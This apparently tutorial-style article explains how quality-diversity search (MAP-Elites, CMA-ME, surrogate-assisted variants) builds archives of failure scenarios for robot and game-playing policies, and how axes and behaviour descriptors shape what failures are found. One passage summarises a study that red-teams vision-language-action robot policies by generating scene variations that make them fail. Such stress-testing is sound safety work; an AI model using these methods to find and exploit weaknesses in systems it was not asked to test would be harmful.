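The search began with random positions and then shifted the players and the ball slightly at each step. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. The first used only random positions and gave an average regret just below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies in ordinary situations. The second kept an archive but filled it only with new random positions instead of mutating those already found. It matched MADRID at first but then fell behind.

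In about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. In about 70 percent, the reference policy scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. The search picked these positions for high regret, so the percentages don't show how often TiZero makes mistakes in a normal match.

### Eleven mistakes that the axes did not separate

The finished archive is a set of maps of the pitch, one for each reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues found high regret everywhere on the pitch, with the highest values mostly near the goal the reference policy was attacking. Neighboring cells tended to have similar values.

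The maps don't show what TiZero did wrong. To find out, Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret across all reference policies and named the mistakes they saw. They describe five in detail:

| Mistake | What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Offside pass | Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside, which gave away a free kick | Kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored |
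| Own goal | Shot at its own goal | Counterattacked, often successfully |
| Weak defense against slow opponents | Tried to block the opponent instead of tackling | Walked past three defenders and scored |
| Poor shooting position | Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position before shooting |
| Missed pass | Ran at the goal and shot | Passed to a better-placed teammate, who scored |

Their full list has eleven entries. In the other six, TiZero shoots while sprinting, runs back and forth without purpose, leaves attackers too much room, sends the whole team the wrong way, hesitates before shooting, or ignores a ball it could reach and score with.

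The ball's position accounts for two of the 42 numbers in a scenario, and many of these mistakes depend on the other 40. Whether a pass is offside depends on where the receiving player and the defenders stand, and whether TiZero misses a chance to pass depends on where its teammates are. With the ball in the same place, one arrangement of the players could lead to an offside pass and another to a missed chance to pass. If both arrangements were paired with the same reference policy, the archive would keep only the one with the higher regret.

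The archive is just as likely to make the opposite error and count one mistake as many. TiZero's weakness against slow opponents doesn't seem to depend on one spot on the pitch, so it could fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues don't count how many cells each mistake fills, so readers can't infer the number of mistakes from the number of high-regret cells.

Even the list of eleven may count one cause twice. Samvelyan and colleagues trace TiZero's weakness against slow opponents to its constant sprinting, and they describe the same behavior when it misses easy shots. Both failures might occur because the policy never learned when to slow down.

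The third axis, the reference policy, was more closely related to TiZero's mistakes than the ball's position was. Hesitation before shooting was TiZero's most common problem in positions where the simulator's own bots beat it, because the bots shoot without delay. The bots also pass reliably to well-placed teammates. A reference policy tends to beat TiZero in positions where its particular strengths matter, so the choice of reference policy can indicate the kind of mistake.

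The ball's position was still a sensible choice for the axes. Regret was highest near one goal, and a search without these axes could have spent most of its time there. The grid made the search look for bad positions in midfield and defense as well. It also made the results readable, since anyone who knows football can picture the situation in each cell. An axis for the type of mistake wasn't available, because Samvelyan and colleagues didn't know the eleven types before they watched the games. Some types are also hard to detect automatically. A program can easily detect an own goal, but it is much harder to write one that recognizes hesitation.

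### Two bottles and an imperfect user

The robot arm study by Fontaine and Nikolaidis used derived features. Each scenario set the positions of two or three bottles within a 25 by 20 cm area, along with five numbers for the simulated user. The user steered toward the desired bottle in a straight line with five intermediate points, and each number moved one point sideways by up to 5 cm. The failure score was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds. The simulation had no randomness.

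The two scenario descriptors were:

Distance = ‖g − n‖

Deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

Here g is the position of the bottle the user wants, n is the position of the nearest other bottle, and d₁ to d₅ are the sideways shifts. Distance ranges from 0 to 0.32 m, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis divided that range into 25 intervals. Deviation ranges from 0, for a straight path, to 0.11 m, and they divided that range into 100.

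A third axis, rationality, measured how closely the user's commands matched those of someone heading straight for the bottle. It depends on the arm's positions during the run, so strictly speaking it is an outcome descriptor.

The comparison of MAP-Elites with random sampling and CMA-ES came out as follows for each pair of axes, with coverage first and then the QD-score:

| Axes | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
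|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |
| Distance and deviation, two bottles | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
| Distance and deviation, three bottles | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

The QD-score is a sum of times in seconds, so dividing it by the number of filled cells gives the average time per elite. In the middle row, the average is about 6.4 seconds for random sampling, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 7.6 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES therefore found slower runs on average in the cells it filled, but MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score because it filled far more cells.

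Fontaine and Nikolaidis could read the answers to their questions directly from the archive. When the bottles were far apart and the user steered accurately, the arm finished quickly. Large steering deviations could lead it to the wrong bottle. But a cell at the 10-second limit means only that at least one scenario with that distance and deviation fails, and most others may succeed.

The failures with one bottle closely behind the other surprised Fontaine and Nikolaidis, because the deviation there was close to 0. Neither axis measures how the bottles are lined up. Bottles side by side and bottles in a line have the same distance descriptor if the gap between them is the same, so they compete for the same cell. The failures with bottles in a line stayed in the archive because they took the longest, and a slower arrangement would have replaced them.

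Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding the alignment of the bottles as an axis and running the search again. More generally, they recommend searching with an initial set of axes, examining the failures, using them to define new axes, and repeating the process.

They also used scenario axes to compare two control methods. The method from the main study treats the user's commands as evidence about the goal and lets the robot determine the movement. Linear policy blending takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's own. This time there was one bottle with an obstacle in front of it. The axes were the sideways distance between the bottle and the obstacle, the user's deviation, and whether the arm hit the obstacle, which is an outcome descriptor.

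Blending filled 69 percent of the cells and the first method 47 percent. Half the cells represented collisions, so a method that never collides could fill at most 50 percent. The first method had almost no collisions, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few it had to simulator delays. Blending caused collisions even when the user steered almost perfectly. If the user tried to go left of the obstacle and the robot tried to go right, the average of their commands could lead straight into it.

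An archive with only the two scenario axes would probably have left out many of these collisions. Runs were scored by duration, so a collision scored low because it ended the run early. Any slow but safe run with the same distance and deviation would have replaced it in its cell.

### Why random scenarios fill a derived axis unevenly

If a tester draws every parameter uniformly at random, the scenarios spread evenly over the archive when its axes are the parameters themselves, but usually not when the axes are derived from them.

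Suppose a tester places two points at random on a line of length 1 and uses the gap between them as the axis. The probability that the gap is larger than g is (1 − g)². A gap below 0.1 comes up in 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of draws, and a gap above 0.9 in 0.1² = 1 percent. Large gaps are rarer because they require the points to be near opposite ends of the line, whereas two close points can be anywhere on it.

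If the tester divides the axis into ten equal cells, about 190 of 1,000 random scenarios fall in the first cell and about 10 in the last. Both cells count as filled, but the best of 190 attempts will usually have a higher failure score than the best of 10. The agent may look safer at large gaps only because the tester tried so few of them.

The imbalance grows when a feature combines more parameters. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) considers an axis that averages n random parameters, each between 0 and 1. The average follows a Bates distribution, which narrows around 0.5 as n increases because high values of some parameters offset low values of others. An extreme average requires nearly all the parameters to be extreme in the same direction, so the probability that the average falls below 0.1 drops from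 1 in 10 for one parameter to 1 in 50 for two, 1 in 3,840 for five and 1 in 3,628,800 for ten.

The deviation axis in the robot arm study has the same problem. The deviation is close to 0 only when all five sideways shifts are small. If the shifts are random, the deviation falls into the lowest tenth of its range in only about one scenario in 11,000, so a random sample of 10,000 scenarios would include about one user who steers that accurately. MAP-Elites found the surprising failures with one bottle behind the other in this part of the archive.

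MAP-Elites reaches rare values more easily because it mutates scenarios that are already close to them. A scenario with a gap of 0.85 can produce one with 0.88, which can then produce one with 0.91. But standard MAP-Elites changes all parameters independently, by random amounts of a fixed typical size, and these changes partly cancel out when the parameters are averaged. With 100 parameters, the average typically moves only a tenth as far as a single parameter does.

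Fontaine and colleagues addressed this with CMA-ME, a version of MAP-Elites that learns which combinations of changes recently filled new cells or improved old ones, and samples more like them. It can learn to move many parameters in the same direction. On mathematical test problems with axes of this type, it covered nearly twice as much of the archive as MAP-Elites. MADRID uses CMA-ME as its search algorithm.

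Another remedy is to move the cell borders. *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (2019) places them so that each interval on an axis contains an equal share of the solutions found so far, and recalculates them after every 100 new solutions. For random pairs of points on the line, ten intervals would then have their first border at a gap of about 0.05 and their last at about 0.68. The cells fill evenly, but all gaps from 0.68 to 1 now share one cell, so failures at very large gaps compete with failures at moderately large ones. This suits a tester who wants the archive to reflect the scenarios that the generator typically produces, but not one looking for failures in rare conditions.

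### Choosing two axes from 25 settings

The more settings a simulator has, the less of the scenario two or three of them can describe. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. They varied 25 parameters, including object positions, camera position and angle, light position, and colors. An archive with two of these as axes would leave out the other 23, while an archive with all 25 as axes would have more than 33 million cells even if each axis were divided into just two intervals.

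Random sampling also worked badly here. Zhao and colleagues ran each scenario four times, looking for ones that a policy sometimes fails and sometimes completes. When they drew all parameters uniformly from their full ranges, 800 scenarios yielded on average none of this kind for the first of three policies, 29 for the second and 179 for the third, because the policies failed nearly every scenario. The same arithmetic probably explains this, since the difference between a scenario and the standard setup is itself a derived feature. The chance that 25 independent values all fall in the middle half of their ranges is about 1 in 34 million, so almost every random scenario changed several parameters drastically at once. Scenarios sampled close to the standard setup were too similar, and the two stronger policies rarely failed in them.

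Zhao and colleagues searched over the 25 settings but filed each scenario by the activity inside the policy's neural network at the start of the run, rather than using any of the settings as axes. This avoids having to pick two settings in advance, but a cell no longer corresponds to a camera angle or a lighting position that an engineer could set up again.

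## What changes when the axes measure what happened in the episode?

An outcome descriptor can give different values to two scenarios that look alike before the run. For example, the delivery robot's glass-door crash and its endless loop both happened in narrow corridors, so corridor width put them in one cell. Impact speed separated them.

Axes that measure what happened in the episode give the tester less control. The search has to simulate each candidate to find its cell, even if that cell already holds a worse failure. The tester also can't set a value directly, because no simulator setting produces an impact at 1.2 m/s. The search has to change corridors, doors and walkers until such an impact happens. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if a search could step directly from cell to cell, because it could then try them all.

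Some outcome cells stay empty whatever the search does. A robot with a top speed of 1.6 m/s can't hit a wall at 2 m/s. If the axes are impact speed and smallest distance to any obstacle, no scenario can fill the cell for a 1 m/s impact at half a meter, because a crash always brings the distance to 0. The tester can work out these limits in advance, but not the limits that come from the policy. For example, the robot may always slow down near people, which would leave the cells for fast collisions with people empty. The tester would want to know this, but an empty cell alone doesn't prove it. Retraining the robot could also make those cells reachable.

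An outcome descriptor may also have no value for some episodes. Speed at first impact is undefined if the robot never hits anything, so the tester needs a rule for such episodes, or they will drop out of the archive. The delivery robot's archive recorded their speed as 0, so the endless loops got a cell.

### A robot that guesses which box a person wants

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that shares an L-shaped table with a person. The person has to label each of three boxes on the table and the robot has to stamp each one, but they can't work on the same box at once. The person picks up a label that fits only one box and heads for that box, whatever the robot does. The robot tracks the person's hand, estimates how likely each box is to be the person's goal, and tries to work on a different one.

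A scenario consists of the x and y coordinates of the three boxes, and the failure score is the time until all the work is done, up to 100 seconds. Bhatt and colleagues searched for slow runs with two different pairs of axes:

| Archive | First axis | Second axis | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Smallest distance between two boxes, 0.05 to 0.32 m | Highest wrong-goal probability, 0.35 to 1 | 27 × 65 = 1,755 |
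| Outcome only | Length of the robot's path, 1 to 5 m | Total waiting time, 0 to 5 s | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |

The wrong-goal probability is the highest probability that the robot assigns, at any time in the episode, to a box that the person isn't heading for:

P(wrong) = max b(g, t), over all times t and all boxes g ≠ g*(t)

Here b(g, t) is the robot's estimate at time t that the person wants box g, and g*(t) is the box the person wants. Suppose the person is heading for box 2 and the robot's estimates for boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This moment contributes 0.5, the estimate for box 3, and the descriptor keeps the largest contribution from the episode. If the robot starts with equal estimates for all three boxes, the value can't be below one third, wherever the boxes stand.

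The earlier study of the arm and the bottles found a failure in which the robot inferred the wrong goal. Bhatt and colleagues chose the new axis so that the search would also look for failures in which the robot inferred the goal correctly. Nikolaidis gives the same reason in his review, explaining that an archive that spreads scenarios over this axis can hold both kinds of failure.

### What the wrong-goal probability can separate

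Bhatt and colleagues report the wrong-goal probability for four runs. The runs of 31 and 38 seconds come from an additional search for fast runs instead of slow ones.

| Highest wrong-goal probability | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Long delay | The robot inferred the goals correctly but had to replan its movement |
| 0.4 | 38 s | The boxes stood far apart, and the robot inferred the goals accurately |
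| 0.8 | 31 s | The boxes stood close together, so the robot could switch quickly |
| 0.9 | 77 s | The robot expected the person at the wrong box, with little effect on its own work |

In the run at 0.3, the robot moved in a straight line between two parts of the table and came close to its joint limits or to hitting itself. It had to go back and plan a new path, which took a lot of time. Bhatt and colleagues knew from the low wrong-goal probability to look for a cause other than a mistaken guess. An archive whose only axis was the distance between boxes could have put this run in the same cell as one in which the robot guessed wrong.

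A high value is weaker evidence, because it means that the robot was wrong at some moment but not that the mistake caused the delay. In the run at 0.9, the robot slowed down because it expected the person to go to the box it was approaching, then carried on to that box when the person went elsewhere. The run at 0.8 was faster than the run at 0.4. A tester therefore can't count every slow run with a high value as an inference failure without replaying it.

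A low wrong-goal probability doesn't rule out every problem with inference either, because the robot can get in the person's way when it is merely undecided. For each box the person might want, the robot picks the nearest other box that still needs a stamp, and it weights that choice by the probability that the person wants the first box. Suppose the person is heading for box 2, and the robot gives boxes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Box 2 is the robot's nearest alternative if the person wants box 1 or box 3, so a combined weight of 0.6 pulls the robot toward box 2. It moves into the person's way even though it considers box 2 the person's most likely goal and the wrong-goal probability is only 0.3.

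The numbers in this example are fictional, but Bhatt and colleagues found a failure that happened the same way in the outcome-only archive. The robot headed for the same box as the person, realized this late, and had to go all the way back to another box. They reproduced this run and three others on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. This confirms that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but it doesn't show how often people would move that way.

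Computing the wrong-goal probability requires the person's real goal and the robot's estimate of it at every moment. The simulator supplies the goal because it controls the simulated person. The estimate is available because this robot calculates an explicit probability for each box. A black-box tester sees only the robot's movements, and a neural network policy may not contain explicit probabilities. A tester without the estimate could measure how close the robot comes to the box the person is using, but this wouldn't distinguish a wrong guess from a badly planned path.

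### Predicting outcomes to save simulations

A run of the package task takes a couple of minutes to simulate, and each search used 10,000 runs. Bhatt and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a simulation's result from the scenario. Their search first fills a provisional archive using only predictions. It then simulates a selection of those scenarios, places them in the real archive according to their simulated values, and retrains the network on the results.

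The network predicted the scenario axis better than the outcome axis. On average it was off by 0.02 m for the distance between boxes and by 0.08 to 0.09 for the wrong-goal probability. The cells are 0.01 wide on both axes, so it was off by about two cells on the scenario axis and about eight or nine on the outcome axis. A tester can measure the distance between boxes in a finished scenario without a network, but the wrong-goal probability depends on how the robot and the person move.

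Over all the tasks that Bhatt and colleagues tried, only 2 to 4 percent of the predictions landed in the correct cell. The method worked anyway, because the predictions only had to suggest a varied selection of scenarios to simulate. The average QD-scores after 10,000 simulations were:

| Search method | Mixed axes | Outcome axes only |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 67,731 | 18,435 |
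| CMA-MAE | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| SAS, with surrogate | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| DSAS, with surrogate | 106,875 | 19,262 |

CMA-MAE is a successor to CMA-ME that stays longer in regions with high scores. SAS adds the surrogate to CMA-MAE, and DSAS also uses the network to calculate how to move the boxes to change each predicted value.

The choice of axes changed the ranking of the methods. CMA-MAE clearly beat MAP-Elites on the mixed axes but fell behind it on the outcome axes, where even the surrogate methods had no significant advantage over MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues explain that small random shifts of the boxes easily produce different path lengths, which suits MAP-Elites. Long waits are harder to preserve, because a small shift can let the robot guess the person's goal and go to a different box.

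Many cells of the outcome-only archive probably stayed empty. Its highest QD-score was 19,262, so if all 1,000 cells had been full, the average run would have taken about 19 seconds, but even the two examples from the search for fast runs took 31 and 38 seconds. The scores don't show how many of the empty cells were impossible to fill and how many were just hard to reach.

### Do varied scenarios produce varied failures?

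Adding more ways to vary a scenario doesn't guarantee more kinds of failure. When Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the simulated person's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the boxes, the failures broadly fell into the same categories as before. They suspect this was because they had kept speed and rationality within realistic limits.

Bartlett and colleagues provide a larger comparison. They extended INDAGO, a tool that Biagiola and Tonella (2023) presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. INDAGO trains a surrogate model on the scenarios the agent met during training and whether it failed in each. It then searches for the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure and runs the finished agent only in that scenario. Not all of the half-trained agent's failures can still occur, but they suggest where the finished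 agent is weak.

The new tool, INDAGO-Nexus, searches for scenarios that have a high predicted probability of failure and differ from those it has already selected. It measures this difference on the scenario settings, before any simulation, and has no grid of cells. Bartlett and colleagues clustered the failed trajectories to count unique failures, and they also clustered the failing scenarios by their settings.

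For both clusterings they calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters. An entropy of 0 means that all failures are in one cluster. Input entropy refers to the scenarios and output entropy to the trajectories. The medians over 50 runs per tool were:

| Task | Tool | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | INDAGO | 5 | 0.00 | 49.37 |
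| | INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 63.95 | 61.98 |
| Driving along a track | INDAGO | 3 | 61.72 | 34.36 |
| | INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57.06 | 71.90 |
| Walking humanoid | INDAGO | 1 | 28.90 | 0.00 |
| | INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the parking task, INDAGO's failing scenarios all fell into a single cluster in at least half the runs, yet it typically found five unique failures. Scenarios in the same cluster led the car along clearly different paths. INDAGO-Nexus found seven unique failures with much more varied scenarios, from a median of 10 total failures, compared with 14.5 for INDAGO.

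In the driving task, INDAGO-Nexus produced slightly less varied failing scenarios than INDAGO, although the difference was not significant. Its output entropy was about twice as high as INDAGO's. The number of unique failures varied widely between runs of INDAGO-Nexus (median 5.5, interquartile range 6), so the median is a poor guide to any single run.

Input variety is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the variety of failures, but it may still be useful as a search goal. Bartlett and colleagues also compared two versions of INDAGO-Nexus that differ only in their final selection step. One selects the best compromise between predicted failure and variety, and the other selects the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure. In the parking task, the compromise version found 7 unique failures with an input entropy of 63.95, while the other version found 4 with an input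 entropy of 11.72. The compromise version also found more failures in total, 10 compared with 7, so part of the gain may come from having more failures to sort.

In Bartlett and colleagues' driving task, the version that selects only for predicted failure had higher input entropy than the compromise (74.70 compared with 57.06) and found more unique failures (6 compared with 5.5). These results don't support their conclusion that the compromise gives more diversity in every task. The second goal did not reliably produce more varied scenarios or more varied failures.

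The clustering is itself a choice of descriptor. For parking and driving, Bartlett and colleagues clustered the car's positions over time. A car that makes the same steering mistake on the way to two different parking spots follows two different paths, so one defect could count as two unique failures because the scenarios differed. They also padded shorter trajectories with zeros, so an early crash may look different from a late one even if the cause is the same.

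For the humanoid, the descriptor measured only the robot's vertical movement, so a forward fall and a backward fall can look much the same. This may partly explain the count of one unique failure, but a typical run found only one or two failures in this task, too few to show much variety with any descriptor.

### When an axis is tied to the failure score

Bhatt and colleagues chose path length and waiting time as the axes of the outcome-only archive because these were the two main sources of delay. The failure score was the total time, so the axes measured parts of the score. A run with a short path and no waiting has avoided both main delays, so its cell can probably hold only a fairly quick run. A tester might mistake a low score there for evidence that the robot copes well under those conditions, when the short path and lack of waiting describe the robot's good performance, not conditions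 it faced.

The extreme case is an archive that uses the failure score as an axis. All candidates for a cell then have nearly the same score, so the search has almost no basis for choosing between them. The archive ends up with one example for each level of severity.

*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley) calls a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new descriptor values also tends to lead to better scores. It gives two signs of alignment: each descriptor value goes with only a narrow range of scores, and the best possible scores in neighboring regions are similar. In a test, a "better" score means a worse failure. The delivery robot's smallest distance to an obstacle is therefore an aligned descriptor if the score measures how close the robot comes to a crash. A search that keeps looking for new distances will eventually try very small ones and then collisions, but the cells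 for large distances can't contain a crash.

Alignment can greatly affect what a search finds. Pugh, Soros and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in three mazes, with 20 runs for each method. One descriptor was the robot's final position, which is closely aligned with reaching the goal. The other divided the robot's time into five equal parts and recorded which of four directions it faced most often in each part, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. A robot can produce any of these combinations without getting near the goal, so this descriptor is not aligned.

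The QD-score always used the grid of directions, regardless of which descriptor guided the search. In the easiest maze, searches guided by direction did well. In the hardest maze, searches guided by final position scored higher on that grid than searches guided by direction. Only one method guided by direction alone reached the goal in that maze, and it found just two solutions in its 20 runs.

Full coverage can hide this weakness. In three runs on the easiest maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 direction cells but reached QD-scores of only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Many of its elites were robots driving around in a dead end near the start. An archive of failures could likewise have an entry in every cell but only mild failures in most of them. The harder mazes also had strict time limits, so robots with some combinations of directions could never reach the goal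 in time. A cell's maximum possible score can therefore be low even when the descriptor isn't aligned.

Searching with both descriptors at once worked best in these experiments. In the MAP-Elites version, Pugh, Soros and Stanley kept a separate grid for each descriptor, took equal numbers of parents from both, and offered every new candidate to both. A related method based on novelty search was consistently among the best in all three mazes. A tester could use one archive to steer the search toward severe failures and another to sort the failures by the differences that matter. However, these experiments searched for good policies and did not test a fixed one. Failures may be much easier to find than the exit of a difficult maze, and a second archive would then add little.

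Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest a simple way to check alignment, which is to run novelty search with the descriptor alone and see whether it finds better solutions than a search for the highest score. Mazouni and colleagues ran a similar check on the two-legged walker, but their baseline was random testing. Novelty search did better than random testing with some pairs of descriptors and worse with another, so the pairs probably differed in how well they were aligned with falling.

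*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a language model to write descriptors for robot skills and tells it that they need not measure performance, because a later step does that. Leaving the score out is good advice if the tester wants to compare the worst failure under different conditions. But an axis tied to the score can keep mild failures in the archive, as impact speed did for the delivery robot's endless loop.

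### Scenario, outcome and mixed axes compared

With mixed axes, the tester sets some of a cell's coordinates and observes the rest. In the mixed archive for the package task, the tester can choose the distance between the boxes and then look for different wrong-goal probabilities at that distance.

| | Scenario axes | Outcome axes | Mixed axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Corridor width | Path length and waiting time | Distance between boxes and wrong-goal probability |
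| When the tester learns the cell | Before the simulation | After the simulation | One coordinate before, the other after |
| How to fill a chosen cell | Set the values or calculate a suitable scenario | Search until the outcome occurs | Set the scenario value and search for the outcome |
| Possible reasons for an empty cell | No valid scenario has these values, or the search has not tried one | Physics, the definition or the policy rules out the outcome, or the search missed it | Any of these, or the outcome never occurs at this scenario value |
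| Different failures in similar scenarios | Compete for one cell | Have separate cells if the measured outcomes differ | Have separate cells if the measured outcomes differ |
| One defect in different surroundings | Can fill many cells | Shares a cell if the measured outcome is the same | Can fill many cells |
| Same scenario after retraining | Stays in its cell | Can move to any reachable cell | Can move only along the outcome axis |
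| Link to the failure score | Some settings make the task harder | The axis can measure part of the score and limit how bad a failure in a cell can be | The outcome axis can have this problem |
| Information needed | Scenario settings | The trajectory, and sometimes the agent's internal estimates | Both |

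## How can a long episode be reduced to a few numbers?

An outcome axis needs one number per episode, so the tester has to condense a trajectory that can contain many thousands of numbers. For example, when Mazouni and colleagues replicated the fuzzer MDPFuzz, they let Lunar Lander run for up to 1,000 steps, and the simulator records the spacecraft's position, speed and angle at every step.

### Three runs along a marked lane

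Suppose the delivery robot has to follow a lane painted on the corridor floor. The simulator records its distance from the center of the lane at five moments, in units of 10 cm. Positive numbers mean left of the center and negative numbers mean right. Here are three runs:

A = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

B = +1, −1, +1, −1, 0

C = +1, +1, −1, −1, 0

In A, the robot stays in the center. In B, it swings from side to side, perhaps because it overcorrects. In C, it stays on the left for a while and then on the right, perhaps because it corrects too late.

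| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final offset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the squared offsets | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of time at −1, 0 and +1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Offsets at steps 1 and 4 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Offsets at steps 1 and 3 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Means of steps 1–2 and steps 3–4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Changes of side | 0 | 3 | 1 |

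The three runs have the same mean because their left and right offsets cancel out. Squaring the offsets removes the signs, so the mean square separates A from the other two, but not B from C, which contain the same five values in a different order. Separating B from C requires a summary that depends on order, such as the number of times the robot changes sides.

Sampling the offset at fixed times preserves some of the order, but the result depends on the times chosen. Sampling at steps 1 and 3 separates B from C, but sampling at steps 1 and 4 doesn't. Averages over short windows can also mislead. Each window in B contains one swing to the left and one to the right, so B has the same averages as the perfect run A.

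### What each summary discards

Robotics researchers have used most of these summaries as descriptors. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) lists examples from earlier studies, most of which describe the end of the run, an average over the whole run, or one quantity sampled over time. The table below combines some of its examples with a few from the tests described so far.

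| Summary | Example | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Where a robot in a maze ends up | The route and everything that happened on it |
| Average over time | Mean energy of a group of robots | Order and short events |
| Highest or lowest value | Highest wrong-goal probability in the package task | When it occurred, for how long and how often |
| Count of events | Number of passes in a ball game | When the events occurred and how serious each one was |
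| State at a chosen event | The lander's speed at first contact | Everything before and after the event |
| Values at fixed times | Spread of a robot swarm at regular intervals | Whatever happens between the samples |
| Visit frequencies | Share of time with each combination of sensor readings | Order |
| Distance between whole sequences | Number of sensor readings that differ between two runs | Depends on the distance, which yields no axis by itself |

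The final state works well as a descriptor when the tester cares about where an agent ends up. *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2022) used the final x and y position as the descriptor in three navigation tasks. In one of them, a four-legged robot had to get past a trap, and the archive could be read as a map in which the obstacle was an empty area. That search looked for good policies, but in a failure archive the same axes would show where the robot gets stuck and not how it got there. A robot that walked straight into a corner would share a cell with one that circled for most of the episode and then stopped in the same corner.

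Visit frequencies describe how an agent divides its time among states. For an episode of T steps, the share of time in state s is:

ρ(s) = (1/T) · Σ 1[sₜ = s], for t = 1 … T

The term 1[sₜ = s] equals 1 if the agent is in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. The function ρ is the episode's occupancy measure. If chance affects the episodes, a policy's occupancy measure is the average of ρ over many of them. In run B, ρ(−1) = 0.4, ρ(0) = 0.2 and ρ(+1) = 0.4. The mean, the mean square and the largest offset can all be calculated from these three numbers, so they are the same for any two runs with the same occupancy measure.

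Counting pairs of consecutive states recovers some of the order. Run B goes from left to right twice and from right to left once, whereas C goes from left to right once and spends two steps without changing sides. But the number of possible pairs is the square of the number of states, and there are often too many states for an archive even without pairing them. A tester can instead use the share of time spent in one important group of states as an axis, such as the states where the robot is within 20 cm of a wall.

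### Comparing whole sequences

A tester can also keep the whole sequence and define a distance between two episodes. Novelty search and clustering need only distances, so they can work without a short list of numbers. A grid needs coordinates, and one way to get a coordinate is to measure each episode's distance from a reference, such as a normal delivery.

A simple distance adds up the differences at each step, which gives 4 for each pair among A, B and C. Another robot might swing just as B does but start on the right (−1, +1, −1, +1, 0). Its distance from B is 8, twice the distance between B and C, although its fault is probably the same as B's. With step-by-step distances, a short delay can make two similar failures look very different.

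Other distances are less sensitive to timing. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence down into slow and fast oscillations, and keeping only its first coefficients keeps the slow ones. This would discard much of the fast swinging in B. Another option is the normalized compression distance. If C(x) is the length of sequence x after compression and C(xy) is the length of the two sequences compressed together, the distance is:

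NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If the two sequences share many patterns, they take up hardly more space compressed together than one does alone, so the distance is small. Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, cite an experiment in which this distance gave the best results, closely followed by a simple count of differing actions. They add that the compression-based distance requires much more computation.

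### Generic summaries against task-specific ones

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who evolve robot controllers, have compared two ways of describing behavior. Task-specific measures use features that the experimenter picks because they seem relevant to the task. Generic measures use only the robot's sensor and motor values, so they apply to any robot without the experimenter having to choose features for the task.

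Doncieux and Mouret developed generic measures of this kind in *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* (2010). As Gomes and Christensen describe the experiment, a robot with nine sensors and three motor outputs had to collect balls. The most effective measure turned every sensor and motor value into a 0 or a 1 and counted the positions at which two runs differed (the Hamming distance). It did better than the task-specific measure and clearly better than Fourier coefficients and state counts. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, a larger comparison with three tasks and two ways of encoding the controller, found the Hamming distance at least as efficient as task-specific measures.

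Gomes and Christensen extended the idea to groups of robots. In one task, seven robots had to gather in one place. In the other, three robots had to share a charging station with room for only one, or they would run out of energy. Each simulation lasted 2,500 steps, or 250 seconds. The search weighted novelty at 70 percent and task success at 30 percent, and Gomes and Christensen repeated it ten times for each measure.

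Two generic measures have been tested on groups of robots. The first counted visited states by sorting each sensor and motor value into low, medium or high and counting how often the robots had each combination of values. The second divided the episode into 1, 10 or 50 time windows and averaged each value over all robots within each window.

In the gathering task, the number of windows made no significant difference. In the charging task, 50 windows led to significantly better controllers than a single average over the whole run. Gomes and Christensen suspect that this is because the charging task has distinct phases, first finding the station and then taking turns using it, which a single average mixes together. They say this hypothesis needs more experiments.

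The state counts were the weakest generic measure in both tasks. Pairs of controllers often had few states in common, and the distance between two runs with no common state is always the same, however similar their states are. The task-specific measure did best in the charging task, although the version with 50 windows was not significantly worse.

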